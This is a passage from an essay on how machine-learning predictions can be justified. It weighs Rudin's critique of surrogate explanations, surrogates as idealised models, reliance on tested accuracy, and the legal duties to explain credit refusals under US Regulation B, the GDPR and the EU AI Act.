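A justification is better judged by whether it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones than by whether they accept it. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, report an experiment in which justifications written for non-experts helped people do this. Tajouri and colleagues want decisions to be justified "in the eyes of their recipients", which is a risky standard if it means only that people accept the reasons. Miller notes that someone who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. Zhou and Joachims (2023) use "justification" for a motivated defence by a group that has to explain the decisions it makes with a recidivism model.

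### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a surrogate agreed with the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. If it sometimes disagrees, it is sometimes wrong, and people can't trust it or the model it explains. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

The first half of the argument is partly right. If a tree with seven leaves gave the same output as a network for every possible applicant, the lender could use the tree instead. But an explanation can be true without covering the whole model, so it doesn't follow that every explanation of a network is wrong. For the lender who accepts anyone with $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 \ge 4$, the explanation "You have $x_1$, which guarantees acceptance whatever your other inputs are" is exactly right, but it can't replace the model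 because it gives no answer for people without $x_1$.

Rudin also assumes that a perfect copy would be readable. Vidal and Ferry describe surrogates that must match the original on every input in a chosen domain, and note that how hard this is to enforce depends strongly on the kinds of model involved. A perfect copy can be larger than the original, like the list of logistic regressions that reproduced the FICO credit network. Even if a small tree copied the network perfectly, a lender might still need the network during development to find that tree, because in the 90-dataset benchmark, small models trained on a black box's predictions did slightly better than small models trained on the data.

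The practical advice to use a readable perfect copy if you have one still holds. Such copies are rare, though, so the second half of the argument matters more. Rudin says that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, and that people can't know whether a particular explanation is correct. But the lender has both models, so it can run them on the same applicant and withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree.

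This check misses errors among the other 90%, where the surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason, for example by using an applicant's district when the network uses income. Rudin considers this the more important misconception about explanations and suggests calling most of them "summaries of predictions", a name that suits a typical global surrogate well. A bank's risk department can use a summary, but a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her, which a summary may not show.

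Rudin has another argument for readable models that doesn't depend on surrogates being wrong. People often have to combine a score with information that the model lacks. The COMPAS score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge is supposed to weigh it separately. A judge who can't read the formula might assume that the score already covers it, or might count something twice.

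A lender could also use a hybrid model of the kind Vidal and Ferry describe, in which a readable part decides some cases and a black box decides the rest. If a rule list handles 80% of applicants, the lender can give those applicants the actual rule that decided their case. The black box still decides the other 20% of cases, which may well be the hardest to judge.

Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a readable model is about as accurate as the black box, as with COMPAS and in the FICO challenge. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes using a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them) for the reasoning. In a claim for benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and the Bayesian network would determine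 eligibility from them. A claimant could then dispute a particular fact or connection. But the language model still has to translate documents into variables, which Leonelli calls the most technically uncertain part of the design. As with a concept bottleneck, people can see how the variables lead to the decision but not how the model derived those variables.

### Surrogates as idealised models

Defenders of surrogates reply that many useful scientific models are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law explains why heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by about 10%.

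In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses this feature of science to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. The objection is that LIME and similar methods can't give genuine explanations, because they compute something very different from the black box and sometimes make different predictions. Fleisher replies that a model can provide real understanding despite both faults. A related abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, adds that surrogates do this "when things go well".

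Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares short rule lists and small decision trees to toy models in science, such as the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes predators and prey with two equations and leaves out nearly everything else about the animals. Páez prefers global surrogates to local methods such as LIME and SHAP, partly because tiny changes to an input can produce very different local explanations. A global surrogate can at least give a non-expert a rough idea of what the system can do.

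Páez also points out that an ecologist's toy model and a detailed model are both about animals, while a surrogate is about another model. In one way this should make surrogates easier to check. Anyone with access to a network can double an input such as income and run the network again, whereas ecologists can't rerun a forest with twice as many foxes.

The hard part is saying which distortions are acceptable. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that science doesn't require strict fidelity to the truth, but wants to separate idealisation from deception. The example is a model of nitrogen pollution built in 2021 by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and RIVM later removed the simplification.

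A distortion must not change the answer to the user's question. A surrogate that predicts refusals from an applicant's district could be fine for estimating how many people in each district the lender will refuse, but it would be deceptive in a letter telling an applicant why they were refused.

The user also needs to know where the surrogate is inaccurate. The ideal gas law becomes less accurate at high pressure and low temperature, and chemists have corrections for this. A surrogate should likewise be reported with a measure of how closely it matches the network for people like the applicant, and with results from altered cases that show whether the network responds as the surrogate predicts. LIME's linear models often fall short here, as the comparison with neural decision trees showed.

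Páez also requires that the inputs represent things the user recognises and that the surrogate not be a black box itself. A decision tree can grow too large to help anyone, and he thinks only studies with users can show when that happens.

A surrogate that meets all these conditions can help someone understand a network. Babic and Cohen (2023) would still object that post-hoc explanations are "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to policymakers. The comparison with science doesn't fully answer them, because a lender who writes "We refused your application because" claims to be giving its reasons, and nobody uses the gas law to make that kind of claim. Calling the surrogate a summary would remove the insincerity, but it still wouldn't give the applicant a reason for the refusal.

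### Reliability without an explanation

Others think the demand for explanations is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories have often been wrong, so he thinks careful tests of whether a treatment works deserve more weight than an explanation of why it works. He would judge diagnostic systems the same way and restrict them to tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate.

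Maya Krishnan similarly argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people often don't need interpretability to check whether a prediction is justified or whether a model discriminates, because they can use other means, such as testing the model's results and examining its training data.

This position fits the example of the lung scans, and it explains how people can reasonably rely on many things they don't understand. It also avoids the error, common in this debate, of treating a plausible explanation as evidence that a prediction is right.

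A success rate justifies a prediction only for cases like the ones in the test. Suppose a credit model is correct for 90% of applicants. It could be correct for 94% of the nine-tenths who have long credit histories and only 54% of the rest, since $0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.54 = 0.90$. For an applicant with a short history, the model is then little better than a coin toss. A lender can discover this by measuring accuracy separately for each group, but only if someone thinks to group applicants by the length of their credit history.

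The data can also change after the test. The classifier that sorted posts about religion did much worse on web pages than on held-out posts. The pneumonia models had a more dangerous problem, because using them would have changed patients' treatment.

London could answer that the researchers should have tested the models as doctors would use them. That's true, but a trial that sends patients with asthma home is hard to defend once researchers suspect the danger, and these researchers suspected it because they had read a rule. People can learn which tests to run and which to avoid by reading a model, but this doesn't replace the tests, as the data scientists who trusted plots of faulty data showed.

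*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* offers another reply, which appeals to the reliability position's own goal. Outside AI, institutions use complaints and appeals to improve their decisions over time, and explanations help them make the right changes. A loan applicant who learns that two defaults counted against her can report that they aren't hers. The lender may then find that its software confuses people with the same name, and correcting this would make the system more reliable. The paper calls this a qualified argument. Whether explanations improve reliability is an empirical question, because misleading ones could lead to the wrong changes.

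The applicant also has her own claim to a justification, even if her complaint improves nothing. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one person in 20, and she wants a chance to show that it is wrong about her. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) therefore examines whether the explanations researchers produce are useful to the people affected, who may want to discuss and contest decisions.

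Leonelli doubts that post-hoc explanations can ever let someone challenge a model's decision because, he says, challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging an approximation of the model, not the model. This goes a little too far. If a loan applicant uses a SHAP list to find a false entry in her file, she can ask the lender to correct it and run the model again, which challenges the decision directly. She is much worse off if the file is accurate and she thinks the model gives too much weight to old defaults. She can't learn from the list how the model would treat the same defaults in another case, so she can't show that its treatment of them is unreasonable.

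Discrimination is even harder to contest from a single list. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different protected groups. Both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Neither applicant could discover this from their own explanation. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

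### The comparison with human decisions

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold one another. The decisions of judges and loan officers are also opaque. We accept reasons stated in terms of beliefs and goals without examining anyone's brain, although those reasons may be incomplete or made up afterwards. The paper argues that explanations of the same general kind should usually be enough for algorithms.

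A complete account of a network's calculations is more than we ask of people, and probably more than most applicants want. Miller's review of the psychological research supports part of this. People rarely expect to be told the complete cause of an event. They usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, such as why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and one or two causes may be enough.

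People who give reasons describe a mental process, but they also make claims that others can hold them to. If a loan officer says "we refuse anyone with two defaults in the past year" and then approves someone with two defaults, an applicant she refused under that rule can demand to know what was different. A SHAP list with "two recent defaults" at the top carries no such commitment, and the model may approve someone else with the same defaults. The check that Blattner and colleagues ran on similar applicants tests for this kind of consistency, and some tools failed it.

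A loan officer can respond to new information. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' imagined conversations, an applicant says that her defaults came from a short illness and that she has since repaid everything on time. The lender agrees that its general rule may not fit her case and offers to review her application. A model with no input for illness can't take hers into account, however well someone explains the model, so a person needs the authority to override it.

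A lender can test a model by running it again with a different name or sex on the application, but a loan officer may not know how she would have treated a different person. One model may also decide millions of cases, so its mistakes can affect more people than one officer's, though a single correction can fix them all. It therefore seems reasonable to require the same kind of reasons for a model's decisions as for a person's, and also to use the extra tests that a model makes possible.

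### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to give a full account of the model or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

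Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants and picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below. Suppose a logistic regression predicts repayment, and an applicant's income puts her 1.0 below the average on the log-odds scale, while her short credit history puts her 0.6 below. Income is then the first reason and credit history the second.

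SHAP with independent inputs gives the same numbers for a logistic regression, so a SHAP list for such a model should satisfy the rule quite easily. For a network, some ways of filling in absent inputs can assign importance to a district that the network never uses. The letter would then list a factor that the lender's model had not used.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't excuse themselves on the grounds that their model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau said that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

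Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if a circular is withdrawn.

The FinRegLab evaluation suggests that some SHAP lists could meet this duty even for complex models, while some LIME lists probably wouldn't. A lender would still have to show that its tool works on its own model. Even an accurate list meets only a fairly low standard, because the lender can name a factor without defending its use.

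### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

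The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

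A SHAP or LIME list alone fits this ruling poorly. The two applicants assessed by the small fraud network got identical SHAP lists, and neither could learn from them how different data would have changed the result. The company could show them this more directly by changing the data and rerunning the model.

Páez thinks toy surrogates can be a valuable way to comply with the GDPR's duty to provide information about the logic involved. They may well be intelligible enough, but they describe the principles "actually applied", in the Court's words, only if they are faithful to the model. Leonelli, drawing on earlier legal research, says data protection rights offer weak guarantees because they don't require explanations to be faithful. Applicants can use the Court's wording to argue against that reading, although the judgment doesn't set a technical test for faithfulness.

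Tajouri and colleagues say the GDPR's rules apply only to fully automated decisions, which they consider relatively rare. For credit, the limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because the Court ruled in 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who is significantly affected by the decision and believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

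Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 covers only systems on the high-risk list but is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether people can already use it.

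They could also disagree about what would satisfy it, because the Act doesn't define "explanation". In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a version of the paper that proved the informativeness theorem, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc methods would be appropriate under Article 86.

A bank could reply that the article requires an explanation of the decision and the system's part in it, but not of the mathematical function inside the system. It might tell an applicant that her score put her in the highest risk band, that the bank refuses everyone in that band, and that an officer checked her file for errors. This describes the system's role without using SHAP. It is doubtful that it also gives the main elements of the decision, since the applicant still wouldn't know why her score was so high.
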